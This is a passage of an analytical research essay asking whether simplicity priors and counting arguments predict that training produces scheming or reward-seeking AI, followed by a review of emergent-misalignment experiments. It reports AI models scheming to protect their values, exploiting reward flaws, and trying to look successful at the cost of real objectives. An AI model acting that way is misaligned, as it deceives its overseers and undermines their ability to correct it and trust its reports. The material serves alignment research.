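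If we count the whole program, the schemer needs an extra rule that the reward-seeker doesn't. This difference can outweigh the large number of goals a schemer could have. The address of reward takes 31 bits, including the zeros that mark its length. Let r be the number of bits in the extra rule. By the Kraft inequality, the sum of 2^(−length) over all the schemers' goals is at most 1, and adding r bits to each schemer multiplies this sum by 2^(−r). If r is greater than 31, the reward-seeker is more probable under the simplicity prior than all the schemers together.

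If the planner supplies the rule without adding complexity, r is zero and the calculation no longer rules out a majority of schemers. The number of possible long-term goals then counts in favour of schemers. Mallen and Shlegeris list this counting argument separately from simplicity, as another implicit prior that could favour one motive over another when both earn equal reward.

Speed favours the reward-seeker over the schemer, since the reward-seeker can skip the reasoning about how success in training serves a long-term goal. Parameter norm may favour the reward-seeker too. Redwood Research suggests that the schemer's extra circuitry could disappear because it never makes a difference during training, which would leave a reward-seeker. A penalty on large weights would have this effect, because shrinking weights that don't affect the score reduces the norm without lowering the score. Without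 such a penalty, the circuitry could remain.

Redwood Research classes reward-seekers as fitness-seekers, which are models whose final goal is to be selected by training or something that closely leads to it. Another kind of fitness-seeker seeks only a high return on its current action, which is the sum of the rewards that follow, with later rewards usually counting for less. When developers give a single undiscounted reward at the end of a task, the return on every action equals that reward. The two kinds then behave identically in training, and their goals take about equally long to describe. They might still differ in how much computation they need. If each action is a single word or part of a word, a model that tried to maximise the return on every action would have to do a lot of reasoning. Redwood Research finds this kind somewhat less plausible for that reason, although the model could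 store most of its conclusions.

### One general goal or a patchwork

A model could also do well in training without any goal that applies in every situation. Mallen and Shlegeris describe "kludges", patchworks of motives that together earn as much reward as a single general goal would. For example, a coding agent might want to pass tests when it sees tests and to please the grader when a grader is reading its output.

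A general goal has a shorter description than a patchwork of motives. It needs one address, while a patchwork needs an address for each motive and usually another for the context that triggers it. With ten contexts and 17-bit addresses, the patchwork takes 340 bits and the general goal 17. The difference is much smaller if developers use only a handful of reward functions, as Mallen and Shlegeris think they might, because the patchwork would then need only one motive per reward function.

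Measuring speed instead reverses the ranking. A model with a rule such as "make the tests pass" can act at once, while a model with a general goal must first work out what serves that goal in the current situation. But a schemer or reward-seeker can also store quick habits for familiar situations, which makes its description longer. The two kinds of model are then harder to tell apart by either speed or description length.

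Mallen and Shlegeris give a further argument for general goals that doesn't depend on simplicity. On a new kind of training task, a patchwork model may have no motive that fits. If it also has some inclination to seek reward in general, that inclination will earn reward on the task and training will strengthen it. They compare this with how language models learn general patterns instead of memorising each text. The argument is weaker if training includes few kinds of task.

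There is some evidence that context-bound motives occur. Anthropic researchers produced a model that cared about exploiting flaws in its reward when coding but behaved as intended in chat. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rarely schemes, but it has schemed to protect values about animal welfare in some situations and values about avoiding harm in others. Mallen and Shlegeris caution that Claude may hold both sets of values in both situations. Either way, these examples show what training can produce, but we can't tell from them which measure of complexity, if any, was responsible.

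### Average or worst-case computation

Computation cost can itself mean two things. The worst-case measure takes the longest time that a model needs on any input, and the average measure takes the mean over all inputs. To see how they can disagree, suppose that a patchwork model takes 5 steps on familiar inputs and 500 on unfamiliar ones, where it has to search for a rule that fits. A model with a general goal takes 30 steps on everything. If one input in 100 is unfamiliar, the patchwork's average is

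0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 500 = 9.95 steps

The patchwork is three times faster than the general goal on average, but about 17 times slower in the worst case. The average depends on the mix of inputs, and once more than about 5 per cent of them are unfamiliar, the general goal is faster on average too.

The choice of measure also matters for schemers. Hubinger notes that a network's size usually sets a hard cap on how long it can run, which corresponds to a worst-case measure. If a schemer's extra reasoning fits under the cap, it doesn't count against the schemer, which then ranks equal to competing models. On the average measure, the same reasoning counts on every input where the model does it, so adding traps to training would raise the schemer's average.

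Hubinger thought that a preference for short written reasoning might help. This is a preference for low average computation, and a listener objected that it might generalise as badly as a preference for low worst-case computation. Hubinger agreed that it might, and said only that it was another plausible bias whose effects one could work out.

In the table below, P marks answers that follow from a calculation, E marks answers supported by measurements on trained models, and A marks answers supported only by argument. A dash means there is no clear answer.

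| Which is simpler? | The goal's description | The whole program | Average computation | Worst-case computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure or wabi-sabi, in a model that knows both | either, depending on the code (P) | – | – | – |
| Using a known concept or storing a new one | using a known one (E) | using a known one (E) | – | – |
| Schemer or intended goal, complicated objective | schemer (A) | depends on the length of the extra rule (A) | intended goal (A) | intended goal or a tie (A) |
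| Schemer or intended goal, simple objective | close to a tie (A) | intended goal, unless the extra rule is free (A) | intended goal (A) | intended goal or a tie (A) |
| Schemer or reward-seeker | schemer, unless reward has a very short address (A) | reward-seeker, unless the extra rule is nearly free (A) | reward-seeker (A) | reward-seeker or a tie (A) |
| General goal or patchwork | general goal (A) | general goal, if there are many contexts (A) | patchwork, if most inputs are familiar (A) | general goal (A) |

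## Do all reasonable measures predict an unintended goal?

Rankings of two particular goals often reverse when the complexity measure changes. One participant in the discussion under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* makes the broader claim that "for all measures that seem reasonable", or that we can define reasonably well, AI ends up caring about something other than human values. The participant doesn't say which unintended goal a model will have, so the claim could be true even if schemers are simpler than reward-seekers on one measure and more complex on another.

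### The counting argument

The claim rests on a counting argument, which infers that an outcome is likely because it can happen in many ways. Carlsmith sets out a strict version for schemers. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, while a schemer can have almost any goal that extends beyond the current round of training. More possible schemers than non-schemers therefore earn high reward, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

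Carlsmith has more confidence in a looser version, which he calls hazy and admits is not especially principled. There seem to be lots of ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well. Unless we can explain why training would avoid them all, we should take the possibility of scheming seriously. The claim about human values applies the same reasoning to the larger class of goals that don't match human values, which far outnumber those that do.

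Belrose and Pope object that both versions rely on the principle of indifference, which gives every possible outcome the same probability unless there is a reason to favour some. The principle works for the faces of a die because manufacturers design dice to make each face equally likely. It fails if we apply it to the angle at which the die comes to rest, because dice almost never balance on a corner. And if we divide the outcomes into "it happens" and "it doesn't", every event gets a probability of 50 per cent.

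### A parody about addition

Belrose and Pope also construct an argument of the same form with a conclusion that is known to be false. Their example comes from Caballero and colleagues (2022), who trained a network to add pairs of numbers with up to four digits. There are 10,000² = 100,000,000 possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums. The number of tables that assign some sum to every pair, rightly or wrongly, is

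19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 1.10 × 10^430,100,828

The network trained on 992 problems, and 19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) tables, or about 2.75 × 10^430,096,561, get all of them right. Belrose and Pope report that the share of these tables that also get more than half of the other answers right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. Calculated with logarithms, it is roughly 1 in 10^185,000,000. Networks trained on this problem do generalise, which would practically never happen if training picked among these tables at random.

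The parody also predicts that larger networks will do worse on new examples, because they can represent more of the bad tables. In practice, wider networks usually generalise better than narrow ones.

Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can represent bad tables, so the count can't be defended by assuming otherwise. Goldstein's team added a term to a classifier's training loss that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks were almost perfect on the training data but scored below 53 per cent on new examples, where guessing would score 50. Ordinary training reached 98.5 per cent. The bad networks were usually close to the good one in parameter space, so ordinary training found a good solution even though many bad ones were nearby.

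A commenter replied that researchers worked for years to find methods that prevent overfitting, and that nobody has yet done the same work for scheming. On this view, their success doesn't show that it was unreasonable to expect overfitting beforehand. This is a fair reply, and overfitting is also easier to detect than scheming. Developers can measure overfitting by testing a network on new examples, and they can drop any method that causes it, but a schemer would pass those tests. The parody therefore shows that being more numerous isn't enough to make an outcome more likely, but it doesn't show that training avoids schemers.

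### Counting programs instead of functions

Hubinger agrees that counting functions is unsound. He says that his own argument relies on counting the programs or parameter settings that implement them, and that this kind of count correctly predicts generalisation.

To see why, imagine a universal computer that reads its program from a tape of random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. A program that uses k bits and then stops reading appears at the start of the tape with probability 2^(−k), whatever comes after it. Indifference about each bit therefore produces the simplicity prior. Belrose doesn't accept that this counts as indifference, since it gives short programs exponentially more weight than long ones, but both of them are describing the same distribution.

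Suppose a program for addition takes 1,000 bits. It has a probability of 2^(−1,000), or about 10^(−301). A program that fills in its table with random answers also has to get all 992 training problems right by luck, which has a probability of 1/19,999^992, or about 10^(−4,267). Addition is therefore far more probable, even though 10^430,096,561 other tables also fit the training problems. Some programs that fail on new problems are shorter than a random table because they add correctly in training and do something else elsewhere, but they need extra bits to specify when to switch.

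The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes argues in the same discussion that counting and simplicity are two forms of the same argument. In the counting form, the list "the goal is aardvark", "the goal is abacus" and so on is much longer than a list containing only "the goal is helpfulness". In the simplicity form, "the goal is" is a shorter string than "the goal is helpfulness". If a program stops after "the goal is", whatever random bits come next in memory become its goal.

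For example, suppose random bits fill a 17-bit space for a model's goal. There are 2^17 = 131,072 possible fillings, and only one is the intended goal. If 1 per cent of the fillings are long-term goals that lead to scheming, schemers are about 1,300 times as probable as the intended goal. We get the same figure whether we count fillings or compare the lengths of the fixed parts of the programs. But if a schemer needs an extra rule of just 11 bits, its probability falls by a factor of 2,048, and the intended goal becomes more probable.

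Byrnes's version of the counting argument avoids the parody because a random table of sums almost always contradicts the training data, while a random goal need not. A capable model with almost any goal could decide that its best plan is to scheme and give the right answers for now. This assumes that the model can already make such plans. Byrnes says that the small game-playing agents used in many experiments are nowhere near capable of this, and doubts that this is a good way to think about even the best current language models. If something else made scheming impossible, Byrnes would agree that counting provides negligible evidence of doom.

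### What does the count add?

If we have to weight each goal by its simplicity, it isn't clear what the number of goals contributes. A critic in the discussion makes this point with a lottery and a coin. Most lottery tickets lose, so yours will probably lose, but that inference works only because every ticket has the same chance. Almost every possible value for a coin's bias is also wrong, but if the coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, we can still be confident that the true value is close to 0.6, with a typical error of about 0.015.

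The participant who made the claim about all reasonable measures replied that you can still count, as long as you multiply each number by its relative probability. The critic thought it confusing to call this a counting argument, since any correct argument about probability would then be one.

The critic is right that the evidence has to come from what training produces. The odds of 1,300 to 1 in the 17-bit example depend on the assumption that random bits fill the space. If training usually wrote the intended goal there, the other 131,071 ways to fill it would hardly matter.

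Counting parameter settings has the same problem. Belrose objected in the same discussion that it is an empirical question whether more parameter settings correspond to scheming than to a model that really has the intended goal, and that the answer could easily be no. To answer it, researchers would need to estimate the volume of parameter space that belongs to each kind of model, and current methods are much too imprecise for that. Replacing the network with an idealised universal computer makes the count well defined, but the weight given to each kind of model then depends on the choice of computer, and nobody has shown that gradient descent weights them similarly.

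### Bertrand's paradox

In May 2026, a post on counting arguments in AI safety used Bertrand's paradox, a nineteenth-century puzzle, to show why a count needs a measure. The puzzle involves an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle and a randomly drawn chord (a straight line between two points on the circle). Three natural ways of drawing the chord give three different probabilities that it is longer than a side of the triangle.

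| What we choose at random | When the chord is longer than a side | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both ends of the chord, anywhere on the circle | the second end falls on the third of the circle opposite the first | 1/3 |
| A point on a radius, with the chord crossing the radius there at a right angle | the point is in the half of the radius nearer the centre | 1/2 |
| The midpoint of the chord, anywhere inside the circle | the midpoint is within half a radius of the centre, which covers a quarter of the area | 1/4 |

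Each method picks its own starting quantity uniformly. But a uniform choice along a radius is not uniform over the circle's area, because much more of the area lies near the edge than near the centre. Drawing a chord "at random" therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies the method.

We can do the same with goals. If the possibilities are that a model has the intended goal or that it doesn't, indifference gives the intended goal a probability of 1/2. If they are the intended goal, reward-seeking, a misgeneralised proxy and scheming, the probability is 1/4. If they are all the concepts with a 17-bit address, it is 1/131,072. These probabilities differ only because we divided up the possibilities differently, and none of them depends on any fact about training.

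The post compares a space of goals to a map. On the Mercator projection, Greenland looks almost as large as Africa, though Africa is about fourteen times larger. Describing a trained model by its goal alone also projects a very complicated object onto a much simpler one. Goals that take up most of the simplified picture may take up little of the original, or the reverse.

We may also be unable to list goals as separate items. Belrose and Pope discuss a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor about a frog that snaps at flies. In the frog's surroundings, small black dots in the sky are often flies, so natural selection can't favour a frog that aims at flies over one that aims at dots. Fodor took this as a reason to reject the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope conclude instead that the frog has no precise inner goal, and that evolution only had to produce the right behaviour in the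 situations the frog was likely to meet.

If goals that lead to the same behaviour count as one, then "flies" and "black dots" are a single goal for a frog only if we leave out situations such as someone throwing small black pellets at it. Anyone counting goals this way has to decide which future situations to include, and including stranger ones splits one goal into many.

### Is the intended goal rare on almost any measure?

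A commenter on the May 2026 post argued that Bertrand's paradox arises because nobody has specified how to draw the chord, whereas there is a fact about how training produces a model, even though we are uncertain about it. The commenter added that almost any way of setting up the possibilities would make friendly goals rare, unless somebody deliberately built in a lot of specific information. The commenter's example was an enormous network with every possible setting of its parameters. Some settings would produce a superintelligent system, and only a vanishingly small fraction of those would be friendly.

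The post's author called this "a counting argument about counting arguments". The argument is that most ways of setting up the possibilities make friendly goals rare, and that the real one is typical. Calling it typical requires a measure over measures, and we have no more reason to weight measures equally than we had to weight goals equally.

The author also gave a biological example. Of all the possible sets of DNA that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, most would presumably produce something without legs, perhaps little more than a mass of brain tissue. Natural selection made legs common among animals at least that intelligent, although counting the possibilities would lead us to expect legs to be rare. The author used this example to argue that nobody knows how hard it is to find a selection process that reliably produces friendly systems.

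Despite this answer, the commenter's claim is still plausible for networks with random parameters, like the enormous network in the example. But developers don't deploy random networks. In the commenter's invented figures, the chance that a random superintelligent network is friendly might be 1 in 10^9,999. If developers start from a network already trained on human text, the chance might be around 20 per cent, and further training might raise it to 50 per cent. The commenter accepted that nearly all the work is in finding out how training changes the probabilities. On these figures, the count is correct about random networks but has almost no effect on the final answer.

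A similar exchange took place in the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. The defender of the claim about all measures said that, on any reasonable description of a neural network's prior, unwanted ways of generalising vastly outweigh wanted ones. The critic asked why the same reasoning didn't rule out image classifiers, speech synthesis and helpful assistants, which all depend on networks generalising as their developers wanted. An analysis of the prior wouldn't have predicted these successes either. The defender could reply that human values are harder to specify than speech, but that claim is about one particular target and needs its own evidence.

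### Where could information about the intended goal come from?

The claim that most goals are unintended on every measure is partly true. For any probability distribution over a list of M different goals, the probabilities add up to at most 1, so their average is at most 1/M. If the measure has no connection to what the developers want, we should expect the intended goal's probability to be no higher than this average, which is at most 1 in 1,000 for a list of 1,000 goals. This holds whether the measure is description length, speed or anything else.

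This implies very little on its own. The same calculation applies to every other goal on the list, including making paperclips and collecting stamps. It also applies to the correct addition table, which networks learn even though it is one of 10^430,100,828 possible tables. M depends on how finely we divide the goals, as in the examples with 2, 4 and 131,072 possibilities. And 1/M is only an average. If developers happen to want something that is simple on the measure in question, such as accurate text prediction on Hubinger's view, their goal can be much more probable than average.

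Most importantly, developers choose the data and the reward to connect training with what they want. Some of this connection exists before they train a model to act as an assistant. Modern language models first go through pretraining, in which they learn to predict a huge quantity of text, most of it written by people. Later training starts from the pretrained model, so the model's existing concepts and habits are part of the prior for whatever goal it learns next. A participant in the discussion points out that assistants can follow instructions in other languages even when the examples that taught them to do so were only in English. This ability must therefore depend largely on pretraining.

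Such a prior contains information about what people want, but it doesn't have to favour goals that match. Human text also describes liars, tyrants and scheming machines, so pretraining makes those concepts available too. The evidence from current models is mixed. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes a fairly general tendency for models to try to look as though they have performed well, possibly at the expense of other objectives. The author thinks much of this behaviour comes from a patchwork of motives that do well in training, rather than from a coherent misaligned goal or intentional sabotage.

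This supports the view that developers often fail to get exactly what they intend. But many of the failures involve trying to look successful, which would be surprising if models picked up goals more or less at random. Training rewards something close to looking successful, so the reward explains this pattern better than the number of possible goals does.

Later training data can add more information by ruling goals out. Let p be the probability of the intended goal before some new data, and let w be the total probability of the goals that the data rule out. If the intended goal fits the data, its new probability is

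p / (1 − w)

Ruling out rival goals raises the intended goal's probability on every measure that gives it any probability, but the size of the increase depends on how much probability the measure gave those rivals. For example, if the intended goal starts at 0.001 and training rules out rivals with a total probability of 0.99, the intended goal's probability rises to 0.1. If the reward is flawed, the intended goal may not fit the data, and training can then lower its probability.

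In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can fail in new conditions. It can lose its abilities, for instance when a change of contrast corrupts what it sees, or it can keep them and pursue the wrong goal. The standard demonstration of the second failure is their experiment with the coin-collecting game CoinRun. They trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and it learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. Both goals fit every training level, so w was zero for that pair.

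A participant in the discussion reports that placing the coin at random in a couple of per cent of the training episodes fixed the problem. A vast number of strange rules would also have matched those episodes, such as going right except in the levels where the coin had moved. The agent learned to look for the coin, presumably because that rule is simpler than a list of exceptions. A small amount of the right data, combined with the network's inductive bias, was therefore enough to correct the goal.

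The agents in the 2022 experiment were far too limited to scheme. A capable schemer would also have collected the moved coin, so the relative odds of a schemer and a model with the intended goal would stay the same on any measure of complexity, no matter how many episodes the developers changed.

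## What have experiments found when they compared solutions by several measures?

In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models to solve one task in two different ways and compared the results by several measures. Most of the goals that people have compared for simplicity, by contrast, belong to models that nobody has built. The experiment concerned emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained on harmful answers about one topic also starts giving harmful answers about others. For example, a model trained on bad medical advice may start to claim that AI systems are superior to people. The paper reports that surveyed experts failed to predict this effect.

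### A general and a narrow way to give bad advice

The researchers trained a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. Afterwards it gave bad advice on about 60 per cent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 per cent of open-ended questions on other topics. This misaligned behaviour across topics is the general solution. A narrow solution, in which the model gives bad advice about medicine and behaves normally otherwise, would also fit the training data.

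The narrow solution turned out to be hard to get. The researchers tried mixing in good advice on other topics, but the model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the examples were bad. At a ratio of 1 to 12 the broad misalignment disappeared, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5 per cent of the time. What worked was a penalty for changing the model's behaviour outside medicine:

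total loss = loss on bad medical advice + β × D

D is the KL divergence, which measures how far apart two models' predictions are. Here it compares the model in training with the original chat model on topics other than medicine, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With a strong penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

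A weaker penalty sometimes hid the general solution without removing it. Such a model seemed narrow but showed broad misalignment when the researchers scaled up its trained parameters. They left these models out of the comparison.

They trained a general and a narrow solution in each of three set-ups, all of which alter one layer of a 48-layer model. The simplest set-up uses a steering vector, a list of numbers that the model adds to its activations at that layer. The other two use adapters, which change a weight matrix W₀ to W₀ + AB. In the rank-1 adapter, A is a single column of numbers and B is a single row. In the rank-32 adapter, A has 32 columns and B has 32 rows. All three are small changes, though each involves more than the 13 numbers that Morris and colleagues trained. The two solutions in each pair have the same number of trained parameters, so they are equally complex by that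 measure.

### Norm, noise and pretraining text

Soligo and colleagues first scaled each solution to a range of parameter norms and measured its loss on the medical examples at each one. The general solution reached a low loss at a smaller norm. It also had the lower loss when each solution was at its own best norm.

They then added noise to the trained numbers:

x' = √(1 − ε²) x + εy

Here x is the trained solution, y is a direction at right angles to it, and ε is the strength of the noise. The loss rose more for the narrow solution at every noise level in all three set-ups.

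Another comparison measured how much each solution changed the model's predictions on text like its pretraining data. When the two solutions had the same norm, the general one changed the predictions more than the narrow one did. The researchers take this as a sign that the model already uses the concept of general misalignment a lot. If so, it may take little information to specify a pointer to that concept.

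Finally, they took models with the narrow solution, removed the penalty, and continued training. The steering vector and the adapters all went back to the general solution.

These results are not fully independent of one another. If y has the same length as x, as it must for the formula to preserve the overall length, a solution with a larger norm also receives more noise. The narrow solutions usually needed a larger norm, so the extra noise could explain part of their fragility. The formula also shrinks x, to 80 per cent of its size when ε is 0.6, so the noise test partly repeats the scaling test.

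| Comparison | Solution it favours | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss at a given norm | general | loss and norm |
| Rise in loss under noise | general | loss, and probably norm |
| Effect on pretraining text at a given norm | general | norm and the choice of text |
| Further training without the penalty | general | mainly loss |
| Change in the model's answers | narrow | distance from the original model |

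The last row comes from a side result, which shows that the ranking depends on the measure even in this experiment. The general solution had about twice the KL divergence from the original chat model, on both medical and general questions, so a small change in the parameters had produced a large change in behaviour. A penalty on parameter changes favours the general solution, while a large enough penalty on behaviour changes favours the narrow one, and the researchers used the second kind of penalty to obtain the narrow solution.

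Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis and that they haven't tested whether the measures can predict how a model will generalise.

### Lower loss or greater simplicity?

The general solution had a lower loss on the training data than the other solution. With 6,000 examples, an advantage of only 0.01 bits per example would add up to 60 bits, which is more than the 50 bits that Carlsmith gives as the most a schemer could save on its goal. The difference in loss might therefore explain the outcome even if simplicity had no effect.

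It may seem odd that a model that is bad at everything should imitate bad medical advice better than a specialist. One of the researchers suggested that the narrow solution needs a gate, something like "if the question is medical, give bad advice", and that the gate is imperfect. The usual training loss punishes rare, confident mistakes heavily. Suppose the general model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.9, which costs log₂(1/0.9) = 0.15 bits. The narrow model gives it a probability of 0.95 when the gate opens, but only 0.001 when it fails to open, which happens 2 per cent of the time. Its average cost is

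0.98 × log₂(1/0.95) + 0.02 × log₂(1/0.001) ≈ 0.27 bits

The narrow model gives the bad answer a higher probability on average, yet its loss is nearly twice as high.

A critic objected that language models are very good at recognising medical questions, and that a model in doubt could open the gate anyway. Another participant replied that even if the gate doesn't fail outright, a narrow model that is only 95 per cent sure a question is medical has to hedge its answer a little, while the general model never has to. For example, someone who asks about a pain in the jaw may need a doctor or a dentist. If this is right, narrow models should be less confident in their bad advice when a question is less clearly medical, which researchers could check.

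The critic's suggestion also helps explain why the narrow solution didn't last. While the penalty applies, opening the gate in doubtful cases risks changing answers outside medicine. Once the penalty is removed, only medical training examples remain, so training no longer discourages a gate that is always open.

On this account, simplicity and low loss are hard to separate, because the gate that makes the narrow solution longer to describe also raises its loss. Training might also find a good version of a simpler rule sooner, so that simplicity lowers the loss a model can reach in a fixed amount of training. A cleaner test would match the two solutions for loss and then estimate the learning coefficient λ of each. *Patterning* (2026) explains that λ determines which of several solutions with equal loss an ideal Bayesian learner prefers.

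Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a solution that fits narrow training data just as well without the broad misalignment. They trained one model on risky financial advice using 29 learning schedules, which vary the size of the training steps in different ways. None clearly produced better behaviour at a similar or lower loss. On 24 questions from a test of harmful behaviour, some runs seemed to score about 15 points out of 100 better than others despite a lower loss. On all 320 questions, the largest such gap was about 2 points, so the apparent exceptions were mostly noise.

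In most of the cases Zhang and colleagues examined, lower training loss went with more misalignment. We would see this if loss drives the result, but also if loss and misalignment both reflected how far training had gone. The runs may all have ended in the same region of parameter space. The researchers trained only adapters and didn't measure how sharply the loss rises around each solution.

Some of the effect may come from weakened safety training rather than from learning a general "be harmful" solution, since further training on almost anything can weaken a model's earlier safety training. Zhang and colleagues also trained models on answers to chemistry questions from the website Stack Overflow. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the most upvoted ones caused some too.

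### How general is the general solution?

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's misalignment depends on the topic of the prompt. The researchers used the original model's activations to measure how close 822 test prompts were to the training data, then scored how evil the trained model's answers were. Answers tended to be less evil the farther the prompt was from the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. If the models had simply learned to be harmful, their misalignment shouldn't depend much on the topic.

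For three of the four datasets, prompts near the training data were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. They weren't more open-ended for the fourth dataset, which consists of insecure code, so open-endedness can't be the whole explanation.

The form of the data mattered too, since rewriting advice as computer code with the same content cut the misalignment by about half. Li and colleagues also questioned whether different datasets teach the same thing. Soligo and colleagues had extracted a direction for misalignment from models' activations, and found that the directions from models trained on different data had a cosine similarity above 0.8 (1 means identical and 0 unrelated). In one of Li's models, the directions from medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had −0.04. Removing the insecure-code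 direction from the medical model made it more misaligned.

So "general" and "narrow" are two ends of a range. Most of these models learned something in between, perhaps "be harmful on questions like these". It is no longer obvious that this takes fewer bits to describe than "be harmful about medicine". The direct comparison of norms and losses still holds for the pairs that Soligo and colleagues trained, but it may not extend to other data.

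Measurements of behaviour can mislead too. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once. Most of that recovery came from a difference in the length of the training answers, and it disappeared when the researchers evened out the lengths.

Soligo and colleagues ran no pretraining experiments, so they left open where the broad concept comes from. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) provides some evidence. It used artificial tasks that had a normal and a "misaligned" version, and varied how much of the misaligned version models saw in pretraining. The models then trained briefly on the misaligned version in one domain. For a hard task, more exposure in pretraining made the change spread further, and the rate of misaligned answers in other domains rose from about 20 to 37 per cent of the rate in the trained domain. For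 an easy task, exposure made little difference. What counts as a simple change to a model therefore depends partly on its pretraining, at least for hard tasks.

### From bad advice to scheming

No study found so far has compared a schemer's goal with the intended one in this way, and it isn't clear which side of the debate the medical experiment supports. A schemer's behaviour depends on whether a real opportunity has come, much as the narrow solution's behaviour depends on whether a question is medical. If training tends to remove such conditions, it is less likely to produce schemers. But the schemer Hubinger describes has no separate check for this. It has the same goal everywhere and works out when to behave well, so Hubinger could equally compare it to the general solution. The medical experiment can't settle this, because giving bad advice doesn't require such planning. Soligo and colleagues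 describe the misbehaviour as obvious and not deceptive.

The medical case is also easier to rank than the choice between a schemer and an intended-goal model. The narrow solution is roughly the general one with a condition added, so the general one will be simpler on most measures that count extra parts. A schemer does extra reasoning, but an intended-goal model may have a longer goal.

To repeat the experiment for scheming, researchers would need two models that, for different reasons, give the same answers throughout training, and a way to confirm those reasons.

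### Do complexity measures usually agree?

If simplicity realism is right, most measures track the same thing, so the choice of measure matters less than these cases suggest. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* tested five measures on functions that turn seven binary digits into one. It obtained these functions by giving a small network random weights 100 million times.

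One measure was how well the list of outputs compresses, and another was how evenly it divides into zeros and ones. A third was the size of a logical formula for the function. The other two were based on how easily the output changes when one or two input digits change. All five correlated, but they were sensitive to different regularities. For example, the list 10101010… compresses very well, but it looks complex on the second measure because it has equal numbers of zeros and ones.

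Two measures that correlate over many functions can still rank a particular pair differently. For example, a very short program can compute parity, which is 1 if the input has an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. But changing any digit of the input always changes the output, so parity is as complex as possible on a measure of sensitivity to single digits. Its formula for seven-digit inputs, written as alternatives joined by "or", needs 64 terms, the most that any function of seven digits can need. Random weights very rarely produce parity, so cases like this hardly affect the correlation.

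*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) tested 24 measures, many based on norm or flatness, on thousands of trained image classifiers. The researchers changed one thing at a time, such as the number of layers or training images, and checked whether each measure predicted which of two networks would do worse on new images. Some measures did well on average, but each of the 24 had at least one setting in which its prediction was wrong every time.

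Dziugaite and colleagues compared the measures with errors on new images, not with one another. Their results still imply some disagreement among the measures, because when one measure ranks a pair of networks correctly and another ranks it wrongly, the two have ranked the pair in opposite orders. For instance, measures based on norm did best when the researchers changed the learning rate, while a few measures related to flatness did best when they changed the number of layers.

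The best evidence for agreement concerns description length and the learning coefficient. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, give a simple reason to expect the two to match. Suppose that a network has d parameters and we store each one rounded to the nearest point on a grid with spacing h. The rounded network could lie anywhere in a cell with a volume of about h^d. The settings that raise the loss by no more than ε have a volume of roughly ε^λ, and the cell has to fit among them:

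h^d ≤ ε^λ

A spacing of h takes about log₂(1/h) bits per parameter, so the number of bits we need is about

b = (λ/d) × log₂(1/ε)

If ε is 1/16, each parameter needs 2 bits when λ is half of d and half a bit when λ is an eighth of d. A network with a lower λ therefore needs a less precise description.

Urdshals and colleagues tested this on the Pythia language models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. At different stages of training, they measured how few values each parameter could take before the loss rose by 0.5. Over long stretches of training, this number increased almost linearly with their estimate of λ (R² = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit). However, both quantities rise during training, so they would correlate even if neither depended on the other. The fits also leave out some stages of training, and estimates of λ for large networks are still uncertain.

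The match was looser for other kinds of damage. Networks with a higher λ mostly tolerated less noise when the noise was proportional to each parameter, as the theory predicts. The pattern was more complicated for noise of a fixed size, probably because the parameters change in size during training. Robustness to noise can therefore stand in for description length in only some tests, and researchers have to specify the kind of noise.

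These results concern whole networks at different stages of training. Marty and colleagues came closer to comparing rival solutions when they predicted which clue a network would use, but no one has shown that compressed size and λ agree on which of two solutions with the same loss is simpler.

### Do different architectures share one bias?

A measure might also describe one type of network well and another badly. On the ratio of coarse to fine sensitivity that Chang and colleagues used for image models, a vision transformer scored 3.18, while two ResNets, an older type of image network, scored 1.59 and 0.57. The transformer's score was twice the first ResNet's, but the first ResNet's was about 2.8 times the second's, so the type of network explains only part of the variation. On the older measure, the summed change in output, the transformer and the first ResNet scored almost the same, at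 0.32 and 0.31.

Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, compared transformers with multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), the simplest kind of neural network, on parity problems. In each problem, about half the digits in a string matter, and the network has to learn which ones. Longer strings are harder. Paren could also make the answers unreliable by flipping some labels.

The transformers were better than the MLPs at learning from unreliable labels but worse at learning long strings. With 8,000 examples, both could reliably learn strings of 16 digits. With 80,000, the MLP could learn strings of 22 digits, but the transformer got worse. On 18-digit strings, the transformer scored 50.6 per cent even on its training examples, about the same as guessing.

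Paren attributes the difference to a stronger simplicity bias in transformers. But when the transformer trained for 100,000 steps instead of 10,000, it solved the 18-digit problem perfectly. Someone who saw only the shorter runs might have concluded that the solution was too complex for the transformer, when the transformer just needed more training. Every experiment that infers a preference from what a network has learned by a certain point has this problem.

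Paren lists several definitions of "simple" from earlier work, including low frequency, few parameters and low Kolmogorov complexity, and expects them to agree closely except on specially constructed functions. Parity is one such exception, so it is a useful test but perhaps a poor guide to ordinary tasks. The difference between the architectures also shrank when the data contained two features that could each predict the label. With at least 80,000 examples, both types of network learned to use the better feature.

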